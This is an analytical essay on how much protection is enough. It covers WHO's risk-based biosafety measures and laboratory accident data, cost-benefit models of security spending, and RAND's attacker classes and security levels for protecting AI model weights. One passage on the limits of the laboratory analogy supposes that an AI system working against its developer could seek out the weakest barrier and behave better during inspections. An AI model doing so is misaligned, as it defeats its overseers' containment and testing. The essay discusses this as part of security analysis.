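WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual*, fourth edition (2020), replaces biosafety levels with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to all work with biological agents and are enough for most clinical and diagnostic laboratories. A laboratory adds heightened measures, such as a safety cabinet for work that creates droplets, to deal with a particular risk. Maximum containment corresponds to the old BSL-4. According to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, topics formerly under BSL-2 and BSL-3 now fall under heightened measures.

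To choose among them, a laboratory rates the likelihood of an exposure or release as unlikely, possible or likely, and the consequences as negligible, moderate or severe. The two ratings together give an initial risk. The laboratory compares this with the risk it will accept, adds measures, and estimates the residual risk. Except in the last row, WHO's examples assume an agent that spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to treatment.

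| Work | Initial risk | Measures | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a killed sample | Very low | Core | Very low |
| Looking at a sputum smear under a microscope | Low | Core | Very low |
| Growing the agent on solid medium to test antibiotics | Medium | Core, respirator | Low |
| Growing less than 50 ml to identify strains | High | Core, safety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | High | Core, safety cabinet, respirator | Medium |
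| Similar work with an agent eradicated worldwide | Very high | Maximum containment | Medium |

The first five rows run from very low to high initial risk, although the type of agent stays the same. In the last row, the most elaborate protection available still leaves more risk than a basic laboratory does with a killed sample, so strong containment is a sign that the work is dangerous and doesn't mean that the remaining risk is small.

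Cost was a large part of the argument for the change. Kojima and colleagues, several of whom worked on the new manual, wrote that laboratories had usually handled agents such as Ebola virus only in high containment, whatever the procedure, and that this might have contributed to an unnecessary spread of expensive facilities. Budgets often neglected running costs. Most laboratories, especially in poorer countries, could not build and maintain such facilities without long-term outside funding, and many lacked local engineers to repair them. A complex facility could also take money from everyday work and leave lower-profile laboratories more exposed to accidents. Kojima and colleagues saw no evidence that complex containment made anyone safer during routine diagnosis, or during research without large volumes or high concentrations.

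Extra protection can also create risk. WHO warns that several layers of gloves reduce dexterity, which makes mistakes more likely, and that staff can contaminate themselves while removing complicated protective clothing. WHO applies the same reasoning to safety cabinets. The common Class II cabinet protects both the worker and the sample, but the cabinet's position or the room's ventilation can easily disrupt its complex airflow. Where the sample does not need protecting, WHO suggests that the simpler Class I cabinet may be more sustainable.

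The new approach also has a weakness. Beyond what the law requires, each organisation sets its own acceptable risk in proportion to its situation and resources, and WHO expects the results to vary considerably between laboratories and countries. A poor laboratory could justify accepting more risk because safety is expensive, much as the NRC appeared to let the cost of guarding reactors shape its account of the attackers. WHO says a laboratory must not raise its acceptable risk to avoid finding the resources, and that the work should not proceed without them, but stating this rule does not ensure that laboratories follow it. A fixed level at least stops a laboratory from justifying precautions below the minimum.

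### What the accident record shows

The case for spending less on buildings and more on people depends on the claim that people cause most accidents. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, accident databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 94 usable reports covering 309 infected people, eight of whom died. They attributed 69.3 per cent of the infections to procedural errors, 7.4 per cent to needlesticks and 7.1 per cent to spills. About four in five infections involved agents in risk group 2, and only three people caught a group 4 agent.

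The 69 per cent figure is weaker than it looks. Half of all the infections came from one bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and 109 of those occurred in one American outbreak among students and laboratory staff. The review attributes 150 of the 154 *Salmonella* Typhimurium cases to procedural error. Among the other 155 infections, procedural error accounts for roughly 64, or 41 per cent. The review also defines procedural error broadly, including suspected as well as identified breaches, inadequate training and the wrong choice of protective equipment, and its list of causes has no separate category for a failure of the building.

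The evidence behind WHO's change has a further problem. Kojima and colleagues cited a 2016 survey of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories by Wurtz and colleagues to show that human factors, rather than failures of engineering controls, caused most infections. Blacksell and colleagues, including Kojima, later summarised the same survey as showing that most incidents involved failures of infrastructure and equipment, with poor practice the most probable cause. Both readings can be correct if poor practice caused the equipment failures, but then the survey cannot support a clear distinction between human and engineering causes.

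The same review counted 16 accidental escapes, 12 of which went beyond the laboratory's outer containment barrier. Procedural errors caused ten, an engineering failure caused one, and the reports on the other five gave no cause. Some of the escapes were from high-containment laboratories. SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, leading to 13 cases, and the review attributes each escape to procedural error. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* identifies the Taiwanese laboratory as BSL-4 and the other two as BSL-3. The largest escape, in 2019, infected 10,528 people with the bacteria that cause brucellosis after a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant.

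The one engineering failure was at Pirbright in England, where foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drains in 2007 and reached nearby farms. Inspectors found no defects in air handling or filtration in the site's high-containment laboratories. The minister, Hilary Benn, agreed that the drains had long been due for replacement, but said nobody knew how bad they were (Select Committee on Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). It is hard to say whether this was a failure of engineering or of management.

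*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 250 reports of 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Needlesticks and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment were major risk factors, but most causes remained unknown or under-reported. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counted 70 reported laboratory leaks that led to outbreaks among the public. These totals don't give rates, because few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

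Canada requires licensed laboratories to report exposures to agents in risk group 2 or above even if nobody falls ill, which makes its figures more useful. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counted 71 confirmed incidents affecting 132 people, or 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences. Human factors, meaning slips and cut corners, contributed to 62 per cent of incidents, problems with written procedures to 38 per cent, equipment to 34 per cent and training to 32 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the average incident had more than two causes. Human error is the most common cause in this better data too, but a summary that mentions only procedural errors would leave out the part equipment played in a third of incidents.

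In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) found 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024. Only 36 of them, about one in 29, had a suspected or confirmed infection or a blood test that pointed to one, so a review of published infections misses the rest.

A low number of engineering failures may also mean that the engineering works. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* describes the safety cabinet, developed in 1958, as a pivotal advance in preventing infections. American data on one dangerous soil bacterium also suggest that containment works. *Biosafety and biosecurity for Burkholderia pseudomallei and Burkholderia mallei* reports that 84 per cent of 51 releases between 2017 and 2019 happened outside a cabinet or other primary containment. Stricter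 rules may likewise explain why so few people catch group 3 and 4 agents, although fewer people work with them. The record gives much more support to training people to use the equipment they have than to the idea that a laboratory could do without it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A microbe does not look for the weakest barrier. Suppose a building has ten ways out. Nine let through one particle in 10,000, and the tenth, a neglected drain, lets through one in ten. Particles that spread evenly over the ten routes escape about 1 per cent of the time. Something that can find and choose the drain escapes 10 per cent of the time, however much the other nine routes are improved. A second exhaust filter protects well against a virus because the virus cannot decide to go round it. A thief can, and so might an AI system working against its developer. Such a system might also behave better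 during an inspection, which a virus cannot do.

Laboratories also usually know a good deal about the hazard before they set the containment level. They can look up how an agent spreads, what dose causes infection and whether a treatment exists. An AI developer has to discover much of what a model can do by testing it after training. Laboratories do sometimes receive samples from outbreaks of unknown diseases, though, and WHO advises them to treat all such material as infectious until they know more. The containment level for growing SARS-CoV-2 likewise started higher and was later lowered. An AI model can become more hazardous without any change to its weights when its developer connects it to new tools.

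WHO distinguishes "biosafety", which covers accidental exposure and release, from "biosecurity", which covers loss, theft, misuse and deliberate release. Biosecurity has its own risk assessment, which covers who could get access to an agent and what they could do with it. The United States and Canada both have additional controls for agents that could serve as weapons. A BSL-4 laboratory can protect its staff from a virus and still have a vial stolen by an employee. Global BioLabs (2023), a project that tracks high-containment laboratories, judged national rules on biosafety much stronger than those on biosecurity. Because microbes multiply, a thief needs only a tiny sample, and an inventory may never show that it is missing. People guarding model weights face a similar difficulty, and the biosafety levels are the wrong part of biology for them to copy.

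The distinction between agent and activity does apply to AI. A model answering questions in a chat window presents a different hazard from the same model running unattended with access to its developer's code and the Internet. Assigning the model a single containment level either leaves the second use with too little protection or places unnecessary restrictions on the first.

WHO wants laboratories to check, before they choose a safety measure, whether they have the resources to maintain it as well as buy it. The same lesson applies to AI, because the need for upkeep does not depend on whether the hazard can think. An AI developer needs to budget for staff to read the alerts, test the barriers and repair what fails for as long as the model is in use.

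## What does too much protection cost, and can the right amount be calculated?

Overspecification, which means requiring more protection than the stated threat calls for, adds upkeep, takes up people's time and can even weaken security. Economists have formulas for finding the right amount of protection, and they work tolerably well for a company guarding its own sales records. But for a frontier AI model, most of the inputs are guesses, and the answer can change more than tenfold depending on whose losses are counted.

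### What over-protection costs

Gordon and Loeb point out in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) that burying a computer in concrete thirty feet underground would make its data perfectly secure but completely inaccessible. Real over-protection is less extreme, and some of its drawbacks are easy to miss.

Money is the easiest cost to see. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimated that the added costs of US domestic security came to about $1.1 trillion in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Governments and companies spent $690 billion of this directly. The other $417 billion was indirect, including $100 billion for the time passengers lost to airport screening.

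Security budgets seldom include delay and lost productivity, because the people who lose the time usually work in other departments. An employee who forgets a new password can't work until the service desk resets it, and the security team that required the change may never hear about it.

People also find ways around rules that inconvenience them. One computer system kept a list of each user's recent passwords and rejected them, so one user changed passwords repeatedly until an old favourite dropped off the list, then went back to it. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays and costs also led travellers to drive instead of fly, causing 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

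Secrecy and restricted access keep out people who might have found mistakes. Because the NRC does not publish the number of attackers in its design basis threat, the public cannot judge whether that number is high enough. An AI company that lets only a few employees near a model will likewise find it harder to let outside researchers test the model for dangerous behaviour. Mueller and Stewart's accounts leave out this drawback, and it would be hard to put a dollar value on a flaw that nobody found.

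Finally, attention to one threat leaves less for others. Mueller and Stewart suspect that some of the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 could have been avoided if the Department of Homeland Security had been less preoccupied with terrorism. They don't estimate how much. An AI company could make the same mistake by shielding its servers against stray electronic signals before checking which employees can copy the weights.

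### Forced password changes

For decades, organisations made people choose a new password every few months. The practice goes back at least to a 1985 US Defense Department guideline and was meant to stop a specific adversary, someone who has captured a password and wants to keep using the account. A forced change should lock that person out.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reports the first large-scale test of whether forced password changes keep out an attacker who has an old password. The University of North Carolina required a new password every three months, and the researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts there. They cracked at least one password for most of the accounts, including 7,752 accounts where a cracked password was not the last one. Starting from an old password, they tried the small changes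 that people tend to make, such as turning a 1 into a 2 or moving the digits to the other end, and checked whether any of these produced the later password.

With unlimited guesses, as when an attacker has a copy of an encrypted file, the search found 41 per cent of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. It succeeded 63 per cent of the time among people who had already made this kind of change once. A live login page usually locks the account after a few wrong guesses, but a simpler search broke 17 per cent of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.

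So the rule still stopped this attacker more often than it failed. The figures could also be wrong in either direction. The test left out accounts whose passwords the researchers never cracked, and the owners of those accounts may have been more careful in general. But the researchers' list of likely changes was incomplete, so a better search would have found more passwords. They also had no comparable accounts without forced changes, so they could not test whether the rule leads people to choose weaker passwords in the first place. They concluded that it might be appropriate to drop forced changes, perhaps in return for requiring one much stronger password.

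By 2015, British government advice had turned against forcing people to change their passwords regularly. A year later, Emma W explained the reasoning of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *The problems with forcing regular password expiry*. New passwords tend to resemble old ones, and people are more likely to write them down, forget them or reuse one from another account. Given these effects, she concluded that more frequent changes made the whole system more vulnerable.

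In the United States, NIST advised in 2017 that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes. It gave much the same reasons, adding that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. Microsoft removed the requirement from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, calling it "ancient and obsolete", as Sullivan (2019) reported. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned the advice into a prohibition on scheduled changes, but they require an organisation to force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

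The reversal took 15 years from the study to the prohibition, and the old rule persisted after the advice first changed. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals still believed it recommended regular password changes.

### Why unneeded measures accumulate

In 2016 Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked colleagues why the agency was telling the public to change passwords often. According to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*, they replied that it must be good advice because the agency changed its own passwords every 60 days.

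Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that the problem is more fundamental than habit. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but years without one cannot show that it is secure, because an attack may come tomorrow. The claim that a secure password needs at least eight characters therefore cannot be refuted, since no observation can establish that a shorter password is secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by this logic his experience does not refute the claim.

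By contrast, one successful attack refutes a company's claim that its measures are *sufficient*. Evidence can therefore justify adding measures, but it can't show that a measure was never needed. Herley concludes that waste builds up unless people make no mistakes when they add measures.

A reader of the Schneier on Security blog post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), which discusses Herley's paper, objected that security is a matter of degree and that one has to ask "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" Herley's paper does deal with degrees. Suppose someone claims only that a rule *improves* security, and a study then finds that people who follow it suffer as many break-ins as people who don't. Defenders can reply that the rule is like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks, that attackers are using an easier route for now, or that the attack is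 so rare that a fair comparison would need millions of people. Any of these replies may be correct, but if they are always available, no result could count against the rule.

Measures that sound reasonable individually can also be impossible to follow together. Herley cites a calculation that using a different, moderately strong random password for each of 100 accounts would require memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. There is also no agreement on which measures to drop first. A survey of 231 security experts found great variation in how much importance they gave to different advice.

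Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that a failure to see one counts against it. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't work as a condition, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. A written threat model can supply conditions that can be checked. Zhang and colleagues specified an attacker who knows an old password, and could then measure how often a forced change keeps that attacker out. A nuclear plant can similarly hold mock attacks with one fewer guard. If the defenders still win reliably, that is evidence that the plant did not need the guard against that adversary.

 

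Such a test works only if someone can play the attacker realistically, which may be impossible for the rarest and worst attacks. Herley accepts that a measure can be useful even if nobody can test the claim that supports it, and he worries less about one-off waste than about rules that take effort every day. His claim that no observation can justify dropping a measure is also too strong in practice. NIST had no proof that forced password changes were unnecessary, but it dropped them on evidence that they worked poorly and had real drawbacks.

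### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb's model gives a company a way to work out how much to spend on protecting a set of information. Active Cyber (2026) describes it as a widely applied benchmark. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
- *L* is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks.
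- *z* is the extra spending on security.
- *S* is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The company wants to make the net benefit as large as possible:

> Net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

Each extra dollar reduces *S* by less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The best amount to spend depends on how quickly spending reduces *S*. Gordon and Loeb studied two broad classes of formula, *S = v/(az + 1)ᵇ*, with *b* at least 1, and *S = v^(az + 1)*, where *a* measures how productive the spending is. They proved that in both classes the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the *expected* loss, *vL*. If a breach would cost $100 million and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 million and the limit is about $3.7 million.

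The simplest case is *S = v/(az + 1)*. One more dollar then saves *avL/(az + 1)²*, and setting this equal to one dollar gives the best spending:

> z* = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

Suppose an attack on a company's model weights is certain to come and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the theft would cost the company $100 million. Let *a* be one per million dollars, so the first million spent on protection halves the chance of success. Then *vaL* is 10, and the company should spend about $2.2 million, which lowers the chance of theft to about 3.2 per cent.

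Now suppose the same theft would cost society $10 billion, because the thief could use the model to harm other people. The server and the thief are the same, but *vaL* becomes 1,000 and the best spending becomes about $31 million. If the company stops at $2.2 million, society's expected loss is still $316 million. Another $28 million of security would reduce that to $32 million, but would save the company less than $3 million. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) notes that *L* is the loss to the firm, so a company could follow the formula perfectly and still leave most of the danger in place.

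The other inputs matter as well:

| Assumption | Best spending, counting the company's $100 million loss | Best spending, counting society's $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack certain, first million halves the risk | $2.2 million | $31 million |
| One-in-ten chance of an attack | Nothing extra | $9 million |
| Attack certain, each dollar a tenth as productive | Nothing extra | $90 million |

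Less productive security means that the company should give up, while society should spend three times as much.

In Gordon and Loeb's second class of formula, highly vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect at all. Their example is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people may be able to leak the plan that monitoring them all would cost more than it saves. Some AI research secrets may be like this, if an engineer can give them away in a conversation.

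The 37 per cent limit also depends on being able to buy security in small amounts. Suppose the expected loss is $10 million and the only measure that works is a $9 million isolated server room that eliminates the risk. The room is worth buying, even though it costs 90 per cent of the expected loss. Strong protection for model weights often requires large single purchases like this, so a company should not treat 37 per cent as a general rule.

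### A test for counterterrorism spending

Mueller and Stewart applied a similar calculation to public money:

> Benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

By 2009, US governments were spending $75 billion more a year on domestic security than before the 2001 attacks. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more watchful public removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent of the original total. They intended these assumptions to favour the new spending. They then calculated how many attacks there would have to be, without any of this protection, for the new spending to break even.

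| Damage from each attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $200 billion, about the cost of the 2001 attacks | About one a year |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear explosion in a crowded city | One in 30 years |

In the first row, stopping 45 per cent of 1,667 attacks means stopping 750, which saves $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart thought $100 million was a high estimate of the losses from a typical successful attack, and concluded that the spending was excessive.

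They also criticised how the Department of Homeland Security set priorities. The department often scored a target out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for likelihood, then added the two scores. A target with scores of 70 and 0 would therefore rank above one with 45 and 20, even though nobody was going to attack the first. To show that likelihood could be estimated, they pointed to insurers. The median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 in 2009, which implies odds of less than one in 30,000 a year. But the government shared insurers' terrorism losses, so the premium may understate the risk.

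An article from the Cato Institute considers the objection that terrorism is political coercion as well as a cause of death and damage. On this view, defences also provide deterrence and a sense of justice. These benefits may be impossible to price, and they may justify spending that otherwise looks excessive. The article replies that the same argument would support any policy against terrorism, however wasteful. People may want to pay extra for justice, but they need the calculation to see how much extra. Opinio Juris' *Counter-terrorism and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2009), responding to earlier work by Mueller, pointed to a more basic disagreement about whether a country can go on the offensive against terrorists or only guard its perimeter.

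The calculation can include deterrence. CREATE's *Benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism* describes a method that counts deterrence separately from making targets less vulnerable and from limiting the damage. CREATE tried the method on defences for airliners against shoulder-fired missiles. Past attacks alone are a poor guide for such calculations, since there may have been few of them partly because the defences worked.

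The last row of the table is the hardest to settle. If the yearly chance of the nuclear attack is 5 per cent, the spending gains $38 billion a year, and if it is 1 per cent, the spending loses $53 billion. Records of small bombings are little help in choosing between those probabilities. Mueller and Stewart reply that the method still works when a tiny probability is multiplied by a huge loss, and that the difficulty lies in using the result to make decisions. They warn against treating the worst imaginable outcome as if it were certain. They also note that most of the money went on guarding against much smaller attacks, so a 45 per cent cut in the nuclear risk is a very optimistic assumption.

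### Where the calculations fail for AI

Few thefts of frontier models become public, so no useful record of the losses exists. A company has to guess the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and how much each dollar of security helps. In the Gordon-Loeb example, changing one of these guesses by a factor of ten moved the best amount for society to spend from $31 million to either $9 million or $90 million.

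Attackers also react to what the company does, but Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of attack fixed and let spending affect only the chance of success. A thief who finds the company well guarded may try a supplier instead, in which case the spending has reduced the risk very little. Or the thief may go to a competitor with weaker security, which helps the first company but leaves society about as exposed as before. A more capable AI model also justifies a larger operation to steal it, so the loss and the chance of success may rise together, although the formula treats them as separate.

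The calculation should include both the harm that theft does to people outside the company and the harm that security does to them. A company that delays a useful medical model for a year to secure it makes patients wait, and one that refuses outside testers deprives the public of their findings. A company would usually choose too little protection if it counted only its own losses, and too much if it weighed society's losses from theft against only its own security spending.

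People who accept the arithmetic still disagree about what to do when the possible loss is extremely large. Gordon and Loeb say their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. They assume a company that cares only about the average outcome. They consider this unrealistic for a catastrophe, which most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid. Suppose a theft could do $100 trillion of damage and a security programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. On average losses alone, the programme is worth buying if the yearly chance of that theft without it is above one in 50,000. Nobody has the evidence to tell one in 5,000 from one in 500,000, so some people prefer decision rules that do not need a probability.

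A narrower calculation can still help once a company has specified its attacker. Suppose testers playing that attacker succeed 10 per cent of the time. One set of measures costs $2 million a year and reduces their success rate to 4 per cent, and another costs $8 million a year and reduces it to 3 per cent. If the company expects one such attack a year, the extra $6 million is worth spending only if a theft would cost more than $600 million. Experts who disagree about an expensive measure for protecting model weights can then debate whether a theft would cost that much.

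## How are security levels for AI model weights derived from attackers?

A company that has chosen which attacker to defend against still has to work out which measures would stop that attacker. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND researchers sorted attacking operations into five classes, listed 38 ways to attack model weights, and scored each class's chance of success with each one. They then used the scores to help assign protective measures to five security levels. Nuclear operators also choose barriers to stop a described adversary, but their regulator decides which adversary they must defeat, whereas RAND leaves that decision to others.

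### Five attackers and five levels

RAND calls the attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the class with the same number. The people, time and money in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | SL1 likely stops these attempts |
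| OC2: professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee | Months | $1 million, far less for an employee | Major attack infrastructure, or a job at the company | SL3 likely stops these attempts |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading state | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State infrastructure and legal cover | SL4 likely stops most |
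| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

The classes describe operations, not organisations. A skilled criminal group that sends the same attack to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation. The same group runs an OC3 operation only when it puts serious work into one target. A company's promise to defend "against states" is therefore vague, since a state's operation could be OC4 or OC5. An OC4 operation takes up to 100 person-years of work, while an OC5 operation with 1,000 people takes 2,000 person-years if it lasts only two years.

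OC3 includes both a ten-person gang and a single disgruntled employee. They attack in different ways, but RAND judged that stopping either would require about the same investment from a company. SL3 includes the measures against both, so a company that adopts SL3 because it worries only about its own staff would also pay for defences against gangs.

### How the researchers scored the attacks

The main evidence came from interviews with 32 experts. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and four more had done so previously. Company staff know the systems best, but they would also have to meet the levels' requirements. The nuclear industry was in a similar position when it commented on the NRC's design basis threat. RAND published only one combined score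 per attack, so readers cannot check whether company staff rated the attackers differently from government staff.

The researchers listed a method of attack, or "attack vector", if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. They also listed methods that most of the commenting experts considered new but likely, and methods that several experts said attackers had used without leaving public evidence. The list therefore includes some attacks that aren't on record, but only ones that these experts knew about or thought likely.

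The experts gave initial scores, commented on a revised set, and then argued about the scores in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The published scores roughly reflect the centre of the experts' opinions, not an exact average. The researchers overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible when known cases showed otherwise.

A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus any specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, and stealing them may take several such steps. If a theft needs three steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of success, the theft has about a 34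 per cent chance overall.

The scores also mix the attacker's capability with its willingness to act. An armed break-in scores only 2 for OC4, although a leading state could presumably send armed people into an office building. The low score probably reflects reluctance more than inability. A threat model should keep capability and intent separate, because in a crisis a state might become willing to use force without gaining any new ability, and the score would then be too low.

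### From scores to measures

A measure against an attack belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Breaking in through out-of-date software scores 3 even for an amateur, so software updates start at SL1. Attacking through a supplier's equipment or services scores 1 for an amateur and 2 for OC2, so reviews of suppliers' security start at SL2. Bribery scores 1 for both an amateur and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so the formal programme against insider threats starts at SL3.

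Counting all 38 attacks in this way gives the following totals:

| Attacker | Attacks that first become feasible | Total feasible | Attacks with at least a 60 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 14 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 8 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 1 | 38 | 29 |

RAND's totals differ. In the main text, RAND counts eight attacks that are feasible for OC4 or OC5 but not for weaker attackers. Its scores give nine, of which eight become feasible at OC4 and one, a military takeover, at OC5. In the summary, RAND says that only states can carry out "about a dozen" of the attacks.

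The largest increase comes at OC3, mostly because attackers at that level can get at people and buildings as well as computers. OC5 adds only the military takeover, which no company could be expected to resist. SL5 is still much more demanding than SL4, although applying the rule mechanically would have made the two almost the same. The last column suggests this is because an OC5 attacker has few new methods but is much better at the existing ones, so a defence that was good enough against OC4 may no longer be.

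The researchers started from the rule, then considered how measures work together and revised the levels repeatedly with the experts. The lower levels follow fairly directly from the scores, but the upper ones depend much more on judgement.

### The step from SL3 to SL4

Eight attacks score 1 for OC3 and more than 1 for OC4, so measures against them should first appear at SL4. RAND groups measures by what they protect, not by the attack they stop, so the pairings below are inferences from what each measure does.

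| Attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 | Stricter vetting and monitoring of people with direct access to weights, occasional integrity tests |
| Putting pressure on the company, for example through an investor | 1 | 3 | 5 | Vetting of investors, a security team that can overrule other departments |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 | Guards and electronic systems on every route, test break-ins to top security standards |
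| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 | More guards |
| Defeating the physical protection of hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 | Processors that protect the weights during use and resist tampering |
| Picking up stray signals from equipment | 1 | 2 | 3 | A separate room, away from windows, thin walls and untrusted devices |
| Hiding a deliberate weakness in a product or protocol | 1 | 2 | 2 | Audits of the code in all hardware |
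| Reconstructing the model from its answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | Small random changes to the answers, a filter for suspicious ones |

Employee screening that works against weaker attackers may miss a candidate planted by a stronger one. SL3 already includes background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. This may reveal an employee with a grudge or sudden debts, but an intelligence service can choose an applicant with neither and spend years preparing a convincing career for them. SL4 therefore adds controls comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons, and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

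For buildings, SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers. SL4 requires enough guards and electronic checks that even two people working together can't get in without further approval. A planted employee who recruits a colleague would still need to get past someone else.

Other SL4 measures defend against a familiar kind of attack carried out by a more capable attacker. At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code. An intelligence service might take over both people's computers, then propose and approve a malicious change overnight. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights, so other employees have time to notice.

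Limits on outgoing data also become stricter. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is to let approved researchers run any code on the weights but take out only one gigabyte of results a month each, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. Compressed or partial copies can still work well, so RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of that. At 100 gigabytes, one dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to copy the weights, but an intelligence service that controlled all 50 accounts would need two months.

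SL4 instead uses hardware to limit the combined data rate of all continuous connections out of the protected area, for example with a cable that cannot carry data faster than the limit. At RAND's example rate of 5 per cent of the file's size per year, copying 100 gigabytes would take two years however many accounts the attacker controlled. These figures are illustrations and are not all consistent. Fifty full quotas at SL3 would total 600 gigabytes a year, far above the 1 per cent of the file's size that RAND gives as an example limit for the same kind of interface.

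The hardware limit could be very expensive for a public service. Five per cent of a terabyte per year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 250 words of English. A chatbot with millions of users would need many separate protected areas, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, and an attacker who got into several could take a different part of the file from each. Experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since a research server needs to send out far less data than a popular chatbot.

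### Why the number of security layers doubles

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the company must treat the whole system as having failed the test.

RAND's main reason for the extra layers is zero-days, which are unknown software flaws. It scores having a large supply of them at 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

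Some invented numbers show how much extra layers help. Suppose an OC3 attacker has a 15 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, an OC4 attacker 40 per cent and an OC5 attacker 60 per cent. If the layers are truly independent, the chance of getting through all of them is:

| Attacker | Two layers | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3, 15 per cent per layer | 2.3% | 0.05% | Almost zero |
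| OC4, 40 per cent per layer | 16% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| OC5, 60 per cent per layer | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |

Two layers against OC3, four against OC4 and eight against OC5 all leave a risk of around 2 per cent. Nobody knows the real chances, and RAND gives no formula for the numbers two, four and eight, but doubling the layers is sensible if attackers improve this much from one class to the next. The extra layers add little against a weak attacker. Going from two layers to eight reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points against OC3, compared with 34 against OC5.

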